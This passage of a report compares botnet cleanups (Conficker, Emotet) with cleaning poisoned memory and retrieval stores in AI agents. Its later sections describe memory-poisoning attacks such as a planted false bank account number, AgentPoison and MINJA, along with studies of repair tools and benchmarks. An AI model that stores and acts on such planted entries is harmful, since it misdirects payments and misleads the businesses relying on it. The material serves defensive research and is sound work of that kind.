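Researchers at the security company FireEye also worked out the formula, and for about two weeks they bought the domain names first, until they could no longer afford to. According to The Register's *Srizbi spam botnet in failed resurrection* (2008), the attackers then set up new servers, mostly in Estonia, which some 100,000 infected machines could reach for about 13 hours. The attackers sent out a template for Russian spam before the servers went offline. FireEye's method worked, but the computers were still infected, so it required buying domain names indefinitely.

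### How defenders blocked Conficker's domain names

Conficker, a worm (malware that copies itself from one computer to another), appeared ten days after the McColo shutdown. It used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011) cites an estimate that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. The US Department of Homeland Security commissioned the study, which is based on interviews with 15 of the defenders.

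Conficker normally got its instructions by a method that Srizbi used as a fallback. Every day, each infected computer generated a new list of domain names and tried to contact them. The names were spread over several top-level domains (the last part of a domain name, such as .com or .cn).

| Version | Appeared | Names per day | Top-level domains | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | November 2008 | 250 | 5 | Spreads over networks |
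| B | December 2008 | 250 | 8 | Also spreads through USB drives and weak passwords |
| C | February 2009 | 50,000, starting April 1 | More than 100 | Infected computers can also update one another directly |
| E | April 2009 | None of its own | None of its own | Installs spam software and fake antivirus on computers with version C |

To block the names, researchers took the malware apart to recover the formula, then generated the lists for the coming days. They sent each list to the registries that manage the top-level domains, and the registries blocked the names or registered them and pointed them at sinkholes. Defenders also had to check whether any of the names already had owners. One of the names for March 13, 2009 belonged to Southwest Airlines, and millions of infected computers might have overwhelmed its website if the airline had not redirected the traffic to a sinkhole. In a few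 cases defenders shut down a legitimate site by mistake and restored it after the owner complained.

At first the work depended on a few volunteers. A small company, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 domain names a day at its own expense (Piscitello, 2010, *Conficker Summary and Review*). In late January it asked for help from ICANN, which coordinates the world's domain names. Researchers, registries, Microsoft and ICANN met in Atlanta in early February and formed what became the Conficker Working Group. ICANN waived its fees. The start was fairly easy because three companies managed all five top-level domains that version A used. The Chinese authorities soon agreed to block the .cn names.

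Version C then had two hundred times as many names. ICANN and the Working Group had less than three weeks to reach more than a hundred national registries, some of which had out-of-date contact details. The vast majority cooperated, although a few said their countries' rules forbade it and some wanted a court order first. Because the list changes every day, waiting even a day for a court can be too long. Piscitello concludes that blocking names "does not scale", because attackers can add names and registries to the list faster than defenders can add people to deal with them.

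The longer list also had a cost for the attackers, however. A computer with version A or B tried all 250 of its names, so a single name that the defenders missed could reach nearly every such computer that was switched on. A computer with version C tried only 500 of its 50,000. One missed name would therefore reach about 1% of them that day, and if the attackers held one name every day, the share reached after $d$ days would be

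$$1 - 0.99^{\,d},$$

which passes one half only after 69 days. Some members of the Working Group suspected that the 50,000 names were mainly meant to keep them busy, and that the real threat was the ability of infected computers to update one another without any domain name at all.

### Did the Working Group keep control?

The Conficker Working Group believes its biggest success was preventing the malware's author from gaining control of the botnet, and its biggest failure was not cleaning the infected computers.

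The operation largely succeeded, but in March 2009 members overlooked two or three domain names, and the attackers used them to distribute version C, which nearly a million computers eventually received. In April the attackers used the direct connections between those computers to install version E, with which they tried to frighten people into paying for fake antivirus software. The several million computers that still had version A or B appear to have received nothing more.

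It is hard to know how much of that was due to the blocking. The Rendon Group observes that Conficker's author did not seem to have tried very hard, and some of its interviewees thought a determined author would have found a gap. Publicity may have scared the author off. A single mistake by the Working Group on any day could have given the author an opening, so several quiet years suggest that the author had lost interest.

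The blocking also took a lot of people's time. Many members were volunteers with other jobs, and their most common advice to their former selves was to prepare for a longer effort. Registries kept asking when they could stop. One member told the Rendon Group that Zeus, malware that steals banking details, grew so large partly because "we were all working on Conficker."

### Why so many computers stayed infected

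Cutting Conficker off from its author did not stop it from spreading, because it could copy itself without instructions. Symantec estimated in May 2009 that it was still infecting 50,000 computers a day, some of them for a second time. Piscitello gives an estimate of about seven million infected systems in October 2009.

Microsoft released a removal tool in January 2009, but it mostly reached people who already kept their computers up to date. Conficker also switched off Windows updates and security software, and later versions blocked websites that offered help. Some people saved their files to a USB drive before cleaning the computer, then plugged the drive back in and reinstalled the worm. Hospitals had the same trouble with computers attached to medical equipment. An agent operator who restores an old backup would make a similar mistake.

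The Working Group could see infected computers contacting its sinkholes, but it couldn't order the malware to delete itself. Conficker accepted only updates that carried its author's digital signature, which nobody else could produce. The group had to reach the computers' owners instead, mostly through internet providers, and it set up a team for this only after the April 1 deadline had passed. Members later called the cleanup an "absolute failure" and said it was "barely even touched", though one thought it had never been a realistic goal.

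The sinkholes left an unusually good record of what happened next. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, USENIX Security 2015) used logs from February 2009 to September 2014 to compare 62 countries. Nearly a million computers were still infected after six years.

A sinkhole records the internet addresses of infected computers, but many providers change their customers' addresses. In Germany this typically happened every 24 hours, so one infected computer could look like seven in a week, while a Dutch customer might keep the same address for months. The researchers therefore counted the different addresses seen in an average hour. This misses computers that are switched off, but consistently enough to measure a trend.

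In a typical country the infection grew until late 2010, almost two years after the blocking began, and then shrank by a steady percentage. If $H$ is the number of infected computers at the peak and $t_P$ the week of the peak, the number in a later week $t$ is

$$H e^{-\gamma (t - t_P)}.$$

The median country had a $\gamma$ of 0.009 per week, a decline of 37% a year. At that rate, infections halve in about a year and a half and fall by 99% in almost ten years. The decline was about 23% a year in the slowest countries and just over 50% in the fastest. These are net figures, so people may have cleaned more computers than the decline suggests while others became infected.

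The decline was smooth almost everywhere, and Asghari and colleagues infer from this that people cleaned their computers at a constant rate and "non-simultaneously". Conficker is therefore a large real example of staggered cleanup, but not a fair test of it, because no group of countries tried cleaning everything at once. Many owners also seem never to have cleaned their computers, and a shared date would not have helped with them.

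### Why national cleanup centers made no visible difference

By 2011, six of the countries had national programs to clean up infected computers: Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Typically, a center collected data from sinkholes and other sources, internet providers used it to notify affected customers, and a website or call center helped them remove the malware. Conficker did not decline detectably faster in these countries than in the others ($p = 0.54$).

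Six countries are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Staff at the German center, which opened in 2010, also said that much of Germany's response to Conficker had come earlier. But a large effect would probably have been visible, and most of the infected computers were on the networks of consumer internet providers, which the programs were designed to reach.

Asghari and colleagues give several reasons for the slow cleanup. Two North American providers told them that some customers ignored repeated notices and others were reinfected soon after cleaning up. Licensing rules also kept the providers from distributing a removal tool themselves, so they had to send customers to various websites. The providers' efforts may still have helped, since both had relatively low infection levels at the peak.

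Some providers may also have decided that Conficker was no longer worth cleaning up, since its author had lost control of it. This was probably a mistake, because a computer with an old, harmless infection was often vulnerable to more harmful ones. When the researchers compared the Conficker logs with those of GameOver Zeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, 15% of the GameOver Zeus addresses appeared in both. Computers changing addresses could have inflated this figure, but a day-by-day comparison still gave 6%, much more than chance would produce.

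The owners of infected computers were hard to reach. In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the main systems it infected, so these owners seem to have been slower than average to upgrade. A country's level of computer development and its use of pirated software together explained 78% of the variation in peak infection levels, after adjusting for how many people used those two systems. People with pirated copies of Windows often turn off the automatic updates that would have protected their computers.

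Finland's national response team, telecoms regulator and main internet providers had been notifying people of infections and helping them clean up since 2005, so this was already routine when Conficker arrived. The country's infection rates were consistently low for years, which is encouraging, though one country is weak evidence that such a system works.

If the forty companies contained a poisoned report by blocking its sender, they could lose interest in the same way. Their agents would stop causing visible trouble, and removing the remaining false entries would no longer seem urgent.

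### How police took over Emotet

Emotet began in 2014 as malware for stealing banking details and developed into a service for other criminals. Its operators infected computers through email attachments, then sold access to customers who installed their own malware, such as TrickBot and the ransomware Ryuk. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes a network of several hundred servers and names eight countries whose authorities worked together against it.

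The operation had four stages:

1. In January 2021, police took over the control servers.
2. On or about January 26, they replaced the copy of Emotet on some of those servers with a file of their own. Infected computers downloaded it as a routine update.
3. The new file cut each computer's connection to the attackers and had it contact police servers instead.
4. At 1 p.m. on April 25, by the computer's own clock, the file uninstalled Emotet.

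Europol confirmed to SearchSecurity that Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) led the April action (*Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*). SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* instead credits the Dutch police with distributing the update.

The police could have removed Emotet in January. The BKA says it waited three months because it needed to identify the affected systems, both to secure evidence and to let their owners clean them completely. This makes sense because Emotet often brought other malware with it, and removing it at once would have removed the easiest sign that a computer might have other infections. While the police version was running, it showed which computers needed a thorough check, and national computer emergency teams could then warn the owners.

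The wait did little harm because the police file had already disconnected the computers from the attackers. Hasherezade and Segura, who analyzed the file for the security company Malwarebytes, found that it behaved differently if it ran before the uninstall date. So the police could distribute the file gradually and still have every copy act on the same day. If "1 p.m." meant local time, the worldwide cleanup spanned about a day, except for computers that were switched off.

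The Emotet operation is therefore the closest thing to a synchronized cleanup in this history, but it provides little evidence about the value of synchrony. The computers could no longer receive orders to infect others, so $b$ in the earlier model was close to zero and the date of each cleanup hardly mattered. The quarantine made exact timing largely unnecessary, much as a month of drug protection did in the malaria trials.

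### How many computers, and how clean?

The published figures for Emotet differ by a factor of about thirty. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* gives about 1.6 million infected computers, more than 45,000 of them in the United States. SecurityWeek reported about one million. The BKA reported in April that it had redirected "more than 50,000 IT systems" to its own servers.

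These are mostly counts of different things. The 1.6 million covers all computers that appeared to be infected at any time between April 1, 2020 and January 17, 2021, many of which had probably been cleaned or thrown away before the takeover. Investigators also identified them by internet address, so some may appear more than once, as in the Conficker logs. The BKA's figure covers only systems that connected to its servers after the takeover. The 50,000 figure is more useful for judging the cleanup, but there seems to be no published count of how many computers removed Emotet on April 25, so the success rate, $q$, cannot be calculated.

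The removal was also incomplete. The uninstaller deleted the Windows service and the startup entry that made Emotet run. According to the Malwarebytes analysis, it also tried to move the Emotet file to a temporary folder but failed, so an inactive copy stayed on the disk. It did not remove anything that other criminals had installed or make users less likely to open another malicious attachment.

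### Was it legal to remove malware from other people's computers?

The police had run their own software on computers whose owners had not agreed to it and mostly did not know about it. In Germany, the legal basis was a court order that prosecutors at the Frankfurt public prosecutor general's office (Generalstaatsanwaltschaft Frankfurt am Main) call a "hybrid". It combined seizure, an ordinary power to secure evidence, with the use of technical means, and covered systems that investigators discovered later. The prosecutors also relied on ancillary powers, which German law treats as implied by a main power. They mention legal limits in partner countries as a further difficulty.

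Redirecting traffic to collect evidence is fairly easy to justify as seizure. Deleting a program from a stranger's computer is harder to justify that way because it mainly prevents future harm. Critics in Germany argued that the BKA had probably exceeded its powers.

American officials were careful about the same point. The FBI specified in its affidavit that foreign officers, not FBI agents, replaced the malware. The Justice Department added that the operation was limited to information that Emotet's operators had installed, not the owners' own information. Yet in the same month as the uninstall, the FBI itself deleted web shells, small programs that give an attacker access to a server, from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange mail servers with a court's authorization but without the owners' consent.

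Private defenders have less legal freedom to act. Rodney Joffe, who became the leader of the Conficker Working Group, complained in 2009 about a Canadian law against running programs on a computer without its owner's permission. He wrote that the law was meant to stop criminals but also kept scientists and governments from releasing what amounted to a vaccine.

Germany may replace its improvised legal basis with an explicit one. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), a bill the federal government sent to parliament in June, would let the federal police forces redirect dangerous traffic and read, delete or alter attack data on a computer without the owner's knowledge. Officers could break into a private system in a way that let them collect data only if there were an urgent danger, such as a threat to many people's computers, and they had a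 court order. In an emergency a senior official could give the order, but it would lapse unless a court confirmed it within three days. Police would also have to limit their changes to attack data and reverse them afterward, as far as technically possible.

Sven Herpig, a cybersecurity policy researcher, urged the interior ministry to name the risks of such powers, including unintended damage, before extending them. Unintended damage could be a considerable risk for agents. The bill defines attack data mainly as malware, other attack tools and the traces they leave, and it is unclear whether that covers a false sentence in the wholesaler's memory. Even if it does, an officer would have to judge which account number is false, and a wrong guess would damage a business record.

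### How Emotet came back

In November 2021, about ten months after the takeover, researchers saw computers infected with TrickBot download a new version of Emotet. Emotet had spent years installing TrickBot, and the police uninstaller had not removed TrickBot, so the remaining infections could be used to spread Emotet again. Some of these computers may have originally got TrickBot from Emotet, though nobody seems to have traced this.

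Besides a reservoir, Emotet's return required people to write the new version, set up servers and arrange the delivery. The January operation had not removed everyone who could do this. OCCRP's *Europol* (2021) reports that Ukrainian police had identified two Ukrainian participants. Others evidently remained free, and in 2024 police were still asking the public for information about a person they believed had run Emotet.

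The new Emotet sent out waves of malicious email, with long pauses, until the spring of 2023, and appears to have been mostly quiet since. *About Emotet Malware*, an undated publication by Germany's information-security office (BSI), credits the takedown and describes Emotet as "no longer a major threat". If that refers to the present, the takedown can be only part of the explanation, because Emotet recovered from it. Another possible cause is that in 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros in Office files from the internet. Emotet relied on these small programs, so blocking them would have made computers harder to infect again, which neither the takeover nor the uninstaller did.

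### Why the two operations ended differently

Emotet was easier to clean up than Conficker because it was centrally controlled. Infected computers accepted whatever the control servers sent them, so once the police controlled the servers, they could use the attackers' own update system to remove the malware. Taking over a server would not have been enough with Conficker, because the defenders would also have needed the author's signing key. Instead, they had to persuade millions of individual owners to clean their computers, and the work continued after almost everyone had lost interest.

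Conficker's author never regained control of the computers infected with versions A and B, but the defenders had to keep blocking domain names year after year. The Emotet operation cut the attackers off within days and needed much less upkeep. The attackers returned before the year was over by building a new botnet rather than recovering their old computers, and cleaning the old botnet could not have prevented that.

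In both cases the attackers largely escaped the operation, and what they did next mattered a great deal. Conficker's author apparently abandoned millions of infected computers, while Emotet's operators started again. In 2011 police in several countries arrested people connected with a $72 million fake-antivirus business that had used Conficker, but by then the botnet had been idle for two years. The people running a joint cleanup of agents would also not know whether the attacker would keep sending poisoned reports.

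### With agents, there may be no server to redirect

The main difference from botnets is that poisoned memory may not contact any server. The wholesaler's false note contains only a supplier's name and an account number. It doesn't fetch instructions, check for updates or send reports, so defenders have no traffic to redirect and no way to send an uninstaller. They also can't count the affected companies. The Conficker researchers could measure the cleanup for six years because they could still identify infected computers by their traffic, but a company with a poisoned agent looks like any other until someone examines the agent's memory.

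Some attacks on agents use a server, like the attacker's service in the experiments with shared documents. If such an attack appeared outside experiments, defenders could take over the service's domain name and log which companies' assistants contacted it, which might also slow the spread. Defenders could also use a sinkhole against the malicious OpenClaw skills that kept a connection to the attacker open. In both cases, the false entries already saved in memory would remain.

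An infection can persist after its makers are gone, even without a server. Mozi is a botnet of routers and other connected devices that pass messages directly to one another. An update in late 2023 disabled so much of it that many people considered it finished. More than two years later, the remaining devices were still spreading the malware, though nobody was maintaining it. Poisoned documents that pass from company to company could last in the same way.

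For agents, the nearest equivalent to Emotet's update system is a provider that can change the stored memories of all the assistants it hosts. Companies that run their own agents would have to clean them up themselves, as Conficker's victims had to clean their own computers. No coordinator yet exists to ask them to.

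## What does it take to clean a poisoned memory or retrieval store?

Suppose the wholesaler has found the false note about its supplier's bank account. It could wipe the assistant's memory, restore an earlier copy, delete everything that came from the supplier's report, search for suspicious text, or set doubtful entries aside for review. These methods differ in what the company must know beforehand and in how much useful memory it loses. None is likely to reach every copy of the false account number by itself.

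### Wiping and rolling back

Wiping requires the least knowledge, because the company only has to know where its agents keep things, not what the attacker planted or when. It also destroys everything the assistant has learned, such as which customers want separate invoices, and the evidence of how the attack happened. Wiping a retrieval store does less damage than wiping a memory because the company usually still has the original documents and can reload them. But if it reloads the supplier's report with the rest, it poisons the store again.

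Rolling back means restoring a copy of the memory from before the attack, so the company needs to have such a copy and know when the attack happened. By the time of the April payment, the last clean copy could be two months old, and restoring it would lose two months of good notes. If nobody can tell which document the planted note came from, the company can only guess the date of the attack.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes ChronoMem, a system that saves snapshots of an agent's whole memory and can restore a chosen one. Restoring a snapshot does not undo what the agent did elsewhere, such as sending payments or emails. The survey also covers a more selective method, which traces the actions that depended on a faulty memory, keeps whatever has independent support and recomputes the rest.

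Rollback is still poorly developed. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, ranks it as the most neglected capability in the research it covers, with no figures on how long recovery takes or how much recent work is lost. Research on rolling back several agents together is also missing, a serious gap for agents that share files and can reinfect one another.

### Deleting by source or by content

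If the company has kept provenance records from the start, it can delete everything that came from the supplier's report. It will also lose true information from the same source, such as the supplier's delivery dates.

Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, a proposed common format for agent memories, compared seven procedures on a benchmark called PurgeBench. The benchmark plants 30 poisoned entries in a memory store. They fall into five classes, called direct, laundered, dormant, procedural and entangled. An entangled entry combines a harmful instruction with a legitimate fact from a trusted source. Each procedure gets the score

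$$\frac{2EU}{E+U}\times R,$$

where $E$ measures how much of the poison it removes, $U$ how much useful memory it keeps, and $R$ how well the store resists the poison's return. Doing nothing scores zero because $E$ is zero, and wiping the store scores zero because $U$ is.

Deleting entries from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64. It removed four of the classes, but no automatic method removed the entangled entries without wiping the store. If the classes are equally large, removing four of them makes $E$ 0.8, and the score would be 0.89 if $U$ and $R$ were perfect. The lower actual score suggests that the procedure also lost useful memories or let some poison return.

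Deleting entries based on their content worked poorly. Munirathinam tested the content detectors of Agent Memory Guard, a tool from the software-security nonprofit OWASP, and they scored only 0.036. The detectors look for typical attack wording and leaked secrets, but the planted entries were mostly plausible statements. A sentence saying that a supplier has changed banks, for example, is ordinary business text. Other bad entries may be true statements missing a qualification. In an example from *MemSecBench*, an agent saves a temporary payment procedure without its expiry date and still follows it two weeks after it expired.

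The detectors were run without any information about what to look for, which makes searching much harder. A company that has learned the false account number can find most exact copies in its stores.

These results are preliminary because Munirathinam developed both the recovery tool and the benchmark, ran the comparison on one type of store, and describes it as a self-evaluation. Deletion also depends on the memory software. Cognee, one of the five systems that Munirathinam connected to memorywire, does not give outside programs the identifier they need to delete a single entry, so such a deletion request has no effect.

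### Quarantine for human review

An entangled entry in the wholesaler's memory might state that the supplier is closed on Fridays and now takes payment at the new account. Deleting the whole entry would lose the closing day, but keeping it could cost the company money. If an entry from a trusted source looks suspicious, Munirathinam's tool hides it until a person has reviewed it. The reviewer could then remove the payment detail and keep the closing day. Munirathinam hopes software will eventually do this.

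Quarantine doesn't permanently delete anything, but the assistant has to work without the quarantined entries, and the reviewer has to know the business well enough to judge them. If the filter flags thousands of entries, reviewers will probably start approving them without reading them.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) advises operators to isolate unsafe content and record its origin and anything derived from it before deleting it, so that the repair does not erase the evidence of what happened. The wholesaler will need that evidence to trace other copies, and perhaps to recover its money.

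### Removing the poison and keeping the rest

*MemSecBench* tested how well agents repair their own memory, using 310 cases and 24 combinations of agent framework, memory system and model. The researchers first poisoned the memory through an ordinary task, then gave the agent a neutral repair request that was worded the same way in every case and did not identify the bad entry.

Two checks compared the memory just after poisoning with the memory after the repair. A case passed the removal check if the harmful meaning was gone or neutralized, whatever its wording. It passed the preservation check only if every good memory on its list survived in substance. On average, 62.5% of poisoned cases passed the preservation check, compared with 86.3% for removal. The table shows how the results combine.

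| | Good memories kept | Good memories lost |
|---|---|---|
| Poison removed | 56.1% | 30.2% |
| Poison left | 6.4% | 7.3% |

The usual failure was therefore deleting too much. This doesn't affect the thresholds calculated earlier, which depend only on removing the poison, but a company whose assistant loses its customers' preferences in one joint cleanup may be reluctant to take part in the next.

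Results varied widely between setups, so an operator can't infer much about its own agents from the average. With GPT-5.5 and a memory system called A-MEM, agents passed both checks in 93.3% of poisoned cases on OpenClaw, but in only 24.0% on another framework, Hermes. The researchers ran each case once per setup, and the model that judged the outcomes agreed with human annotators about 91% of the time, so small differences mean little. A company that can tell its agent exactly which claim is false should do better than these agents did.

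### Deleted entries that keep their influence

Many memory systems mark an outdated entry as invalid instead of erasing it, and keep it for later audits. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether the mark stops agents from using the entry. They gave five memory systems an old company rule, such as one allowing a single reviewer to approve a software release, together with the stricter rule that had replaced it. Agents running nine models then had to choose between a safe action and an unsafe one.

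No system enforced the rule change in every case. When the researchers supplied the rules as plain text, three systems never recorded that the old rule was invalid. Zep marked it invalid in most cases but did not pass the mark on to the application. Graphiti returned both rules and ranked the old one first, as did mem0 with its default filter switched off.

On Graphiti and this version of mem0, agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling agents to disregard outdated facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%, because nothing in the retrieved text showed which fact was outdated. Removing marked entries before the agent read anything lowered it to zero. The overall rate of 43.1% depends heavily on the choice of scenarios, since agents took the action in 81.0% of trials when their instructions did not address it and in 12.9% when their instructions prohibited it.

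Filtering works less well once an agent has acted on the bad entry and saved its decision, because the decision is a new, unmarked entry. When Shen and colleagues wrote such decisions directly into Graphiti, later agents chose the unsafe action in 71.6% to 83.1% of runs even with the filter on. When Graphiti's own software decided what to keep, only 22 of 358 decisions remained as valid entries, and the rate of unsafe actions was 7.5% to 12.8%. The risk therefore depends heavily on how readily a system saves its agents' decisions.

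The experiments used outdated rules rather than false information from an attacker, but an operator who marks the false note about the bank as invalid relies on the same filter.

### Following one entry through its copies

The table follows the false account number through the wholesaler's systems, adding a few likely copies to those already mentioned.

| Copy | Would a search for the number find it? | What the company can do |
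|---|---|---|
| Supplier's report, in the inbox and the retrieval store | Only if the search reads hidden text in attachments | Remove it from both |
| The assistant's March note | Yes | Delete it |
| The vector that represents the note | No | Delete it and rebuild the index |
| A monthly summary that mentions "new bank details" | No | Write it again from clean sources |
| The shared supplier list | Yes | Put back the correct number |
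| A saved draft of a payment form | Only if the search covers cached files | Clear the cache |
| A record of the April payment | Yes | Keep it in the accounts, marked as fraud, and remove it from the assistant's memory |
| The backup from early April | Not without opening the backup | Clean it or label it unsafe to restore |
| A schedule sent to a customer | Only in the wholesaler's own copy | Warn the customer |

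A cleanup that covers only the March note misses eight of the nine rows. The customer's copy is the hardest to deal with because the wholesaler cannot delete it.

Models very often copy details into new entries. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, planted secrets such as door codes in long conversations, let a model write memories from them, and then deleted the original messages. Someone with access to all the files could still recover 70 of 71 secrets. When they encrypted every entry separately and destroyed the keys to the original messages, 67 secrets could still be recovered from the entries the model had derived from those messages. They also found that the version of mem0 they tested writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table.

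Every leftover copy matters for privacy, but a copy can cause reinfection only if an agent can read it or someone might restore it. The company can therefore deal with the summaries and the supplier list before text in a history table that no agent searches.

Ameur and colleagues propose Linera, a storage system that makes derived entries unreadable without the operator having to find them. It encrypts each entry with a key calculated from the keys of everything the model saw while writing it. If the operator destroys the key to the supplier's report, every entry the model wrote with the report in its context becomes unreadable, including copies in the system's backups. In the tests, nobody could recover any of the 71 secrets. However, a company would have to install Linera before an attack, and the supplier list and the schedule would still be readable if they were ordinary files outside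 it.

This method also destroys entries that merely happened to share the model's context with the bad one. If the operator deletes a random share $p$ of messages, an entry written from $f$ messages survives with probability of about

$$(1-p)^f.$$

When the model summarized whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, $f$ was over a hundred, and deleting 1% of messages destroyed 73.0% of derived entries. When it worked from four messages at a time, the loss was 3.8%. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, the score for answering questions from memory fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with the session summaries, but only from 31.8 to 30.7 with the four-message windows. Deriving entries from short stretches of conversation therefore looks like an easy way to limit the loss in a future cleanup. The model can also rewrite lost entries from the messages that remain.

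### Withdraw first, then rebuild

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, suggest withdrawing all derived entries from use before repairing any of them. Otherwise the agent can act on a bad summary, and perhaps write another, while the operator is still working on the supplier list. The software then rebuilds entries from sources that are still valid and returns them to use only after they pass checks.

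After the researchers deleted, corrected or replaced source entries in six existing memory systems, between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries were still available to the agent. With complete provenance records, the researchers' own method left none available.

The records have to be very nearly complete. When the researchers removed 1% of the links between entries and their sources, 17.7% of the affected entries escaped, and when they removed 5%, 61.8% did. These figures are close to what one would expect if each entry could be traced only through a chain of about 19 links, all of which had to be intact:

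$$1 - 0.99^{19} \approx 17\%, \qquad 1 - 0.95^{19} \approx 62\%.$$

Real agents may lose far more than 1% of links. *Always-On Agents* points out that condensing memories can destroy the record of their origin. If an assistant merges thirty notes into a paragraph and discards the notes, it may be impossible to trace the paragraph's contents back to their sources.

The method did not restore most of the entries it withdrew. After a deletion, it restored 22.4% of the entries it considered repairable in one benchmark and 5.1% in the other. When the researchers supplied a correct replacement for the bad source, it restored 45.1% and 33.1%. The wholesaler should therefore phone the supplier for the real account number, rather than reply to the report, and correct entries where it can. Zhao and colleagues studied outdated information rather than attacks, so the method still depends on someone noticing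 which source is false.

### DREAM and PropGuard

Some newer proposals aim to find poisoned entries that nobody has identified yet. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents DREAM, which reduces the influence of suspicious entries without deleting them. DREAM adds a little random noise to the vector representing each entry and measures how stable the entry is, because earlier work found that poisoned entries react abnormally to such changes. It multiplies each entry's relevance in searches by a weight between 0 and 1. In repeated rounds, it lowers the weights of suspicious entries and raises those of stable, useful ones, so a mistake about a good entry can be reversed.

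The researchers tested it on two published attacks, AgentPoison and MINJA. AgentPoison plants entries that respond to a trigger phrase, while MINJA plants entries through normal-looking requests. The table shows results for agents running GPT-5.4-mini. For AgentPoison, the success rate is the share of tasks in which the attack achieved its final goal.

| Attack and task | Attack success, before → after | Accuracy on normal requests, before → after |
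|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, hospital records (eICU) | 100% → 2.1% | 70.8% → 85.0% |
| AgentPoison, general questions | 60.0% → 0% | 26.2% → 61.2% |
| MINJA, hospital records (eICU) | 90.7% → 1.6% | 69.5% → 77.0% |
| MINJA, general questions | 90.8% → 12.0% | 28.5% → 58.4% |

DREAM also raised the success rate of a group of cooperating agents under attack from 70.7% to 93.0%. However, the method assumes that only a small part of the memory is malicious, and it is sensitive to its settings. Poor settings lowered accuracy on general questions from 61.2% to less than 40%.

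DREAM also never checks whether an entry is true. Its measurements use only the entry's vector, so a false account number in an otherwise normal payment note might not stand out. Lowering an entry's weight doesn't affect files that an agent loads in full at the start of every session, or copies in other systems. DREAM could make a store safer to use while the company looks for the source, but it wouldn't remove the poison.

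*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with poison that has spread through a group of cooperating agents. The software logs each agent's messages, memory and tool results in every round. A small model, trained on simulated attacks, starts from suspicious responses and searches the log for related ones. A larger model then decides which are harmful and where the poison entered. PropGuard corrects that source and has the affected agents repeat their later steps.

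In memory attacks on four arrangements of agents, repairing the source reduced the share of compromised agents from 29.3–45.7% to 5.0–7.7%. In one arrangement, cutting out the harmful parts without repairing the source left 11.3% of agents compromised, compared with 7.7% after repair. The group withstood the attack in 85.0% of tasks with cutting alone, compared with 93.3% with repair. Repair probably did better because the other agents still needed some of the information that cutting removed.

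Yan and colleagues mostly ran PropGuard after only three rounds of interaction, with agents based on GPT-4o-mini, so the results may not apply to current models or to memories built up over months. PropGuard also needs the full history of every agent. The wholesaler could collect those histories for its own fleet, but nobody has them for forty companies. Repeating a step also cannot reverse a payment.

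### How could an operator check the result?

The company should start with the list of copies and inspect each store directly. An agent's statement that it has deleted something is poor evidence, and so is a successful delete command. The inspection should meet the standard in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, which is to establish whether the content can still influence the agent rather than whether one record is gone. So the company should search for both the account number and any claim that the supplier has changed banks.

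Next, it can make a copy of the cleaned assistant, disconnect it from the payment system and ask it to pay the supplier in many different ways. If the poison affects a share $p$ of such requests, the chance that $n$ independent tests all look normal is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

For $p = 1\%$ and $n = 300$, that is still about 5%. Three hundred normal answers would therefore be good evidence that the false number affects less than one payment request in a hundred, but they would tell us nothing about a different false note that nobody thought to test for.

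The company could also test the cleanup method. It could add fifty harmless false notes to a copy of the store, some of them paraphrased or buried in summaries, then run the cleanup and count how many it finds. If the cleanup finds 45, it probably misses around a tenth of real entries of the same kinds. A clever attacker's entries may be harder to find than the company's own.

Having a second agent review the store is of limited use if that agent relies on the same memory. In an experiment by Shen and colleagues, a reviewing agent with its own question but the same memory also chose the unsafe action in 96.3% of the runs where the first agent had. A reviewer needs an outside source, such as the signed contract with the supplier. Narrow automatic checks can also miss outdated entries. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, checking only an entry's format let through 88.6% of them, and checking only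 whether the agent could still do its tasks let through 29.8%. The two checks together caught all of them, but the researchers warn that an entry that passes both may still be wrong in some future situations.

No test can prove that a store is clean. A dormant entry may affect only a request that nobody has tried, and the store may contain falsehoods that nobody knows to be false. Encryption like Linera's gives a mathematical guarantee, but only for the sources that an operator has chosen to delete and the entries recorded as their descendants. If the attacker sent the false number in two emails and the company knows about only one, the guarantee does not cover the other. Ameur and colleagues note that no storage system can remove what the model already knew from training, the same information from another source, or copies that left the system earlier.

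The wholesaler can still make a leftover copy much less dangerous by blocking the false account in its payment system. If the assistant proposed that account again, the payment would be rejected and the wholesaler would know that a copy had survived.

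## When is it better not to clean everything at once?

Every cleanup method produces some errors, so if forty companies use the same method on the same day, they will all make the same errors before anyone can learn from them. A joint cleanup could also destroy evidence, or leave an infection running while everyone waits for the agreed date. If agents become hard enough to infect, operators may not need a joint cleanup.

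### One bad rule in forty companies

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a small file with new rules for recognizing attacks, and the computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected. Airlines canceled flights and hospitals postponed operations.

The cause was a counting error, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). This type of rule had 21 fields, but the software on the computers supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules accepted anything in the last field, so the software never read it. One of the July rules required a particular value there, so the software tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking program had passed the file because it was also written for 21 values.

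According to CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report*, the company trusted that program and the success of four earlier releases, none of which used the field that failed. A cleanup rule with a good record could fail in the same way. Suppose the forty companies delete every note that says a supplier has changed banks. The rule could work well for several rounds, then delete a true note when a supplier really does change banks.

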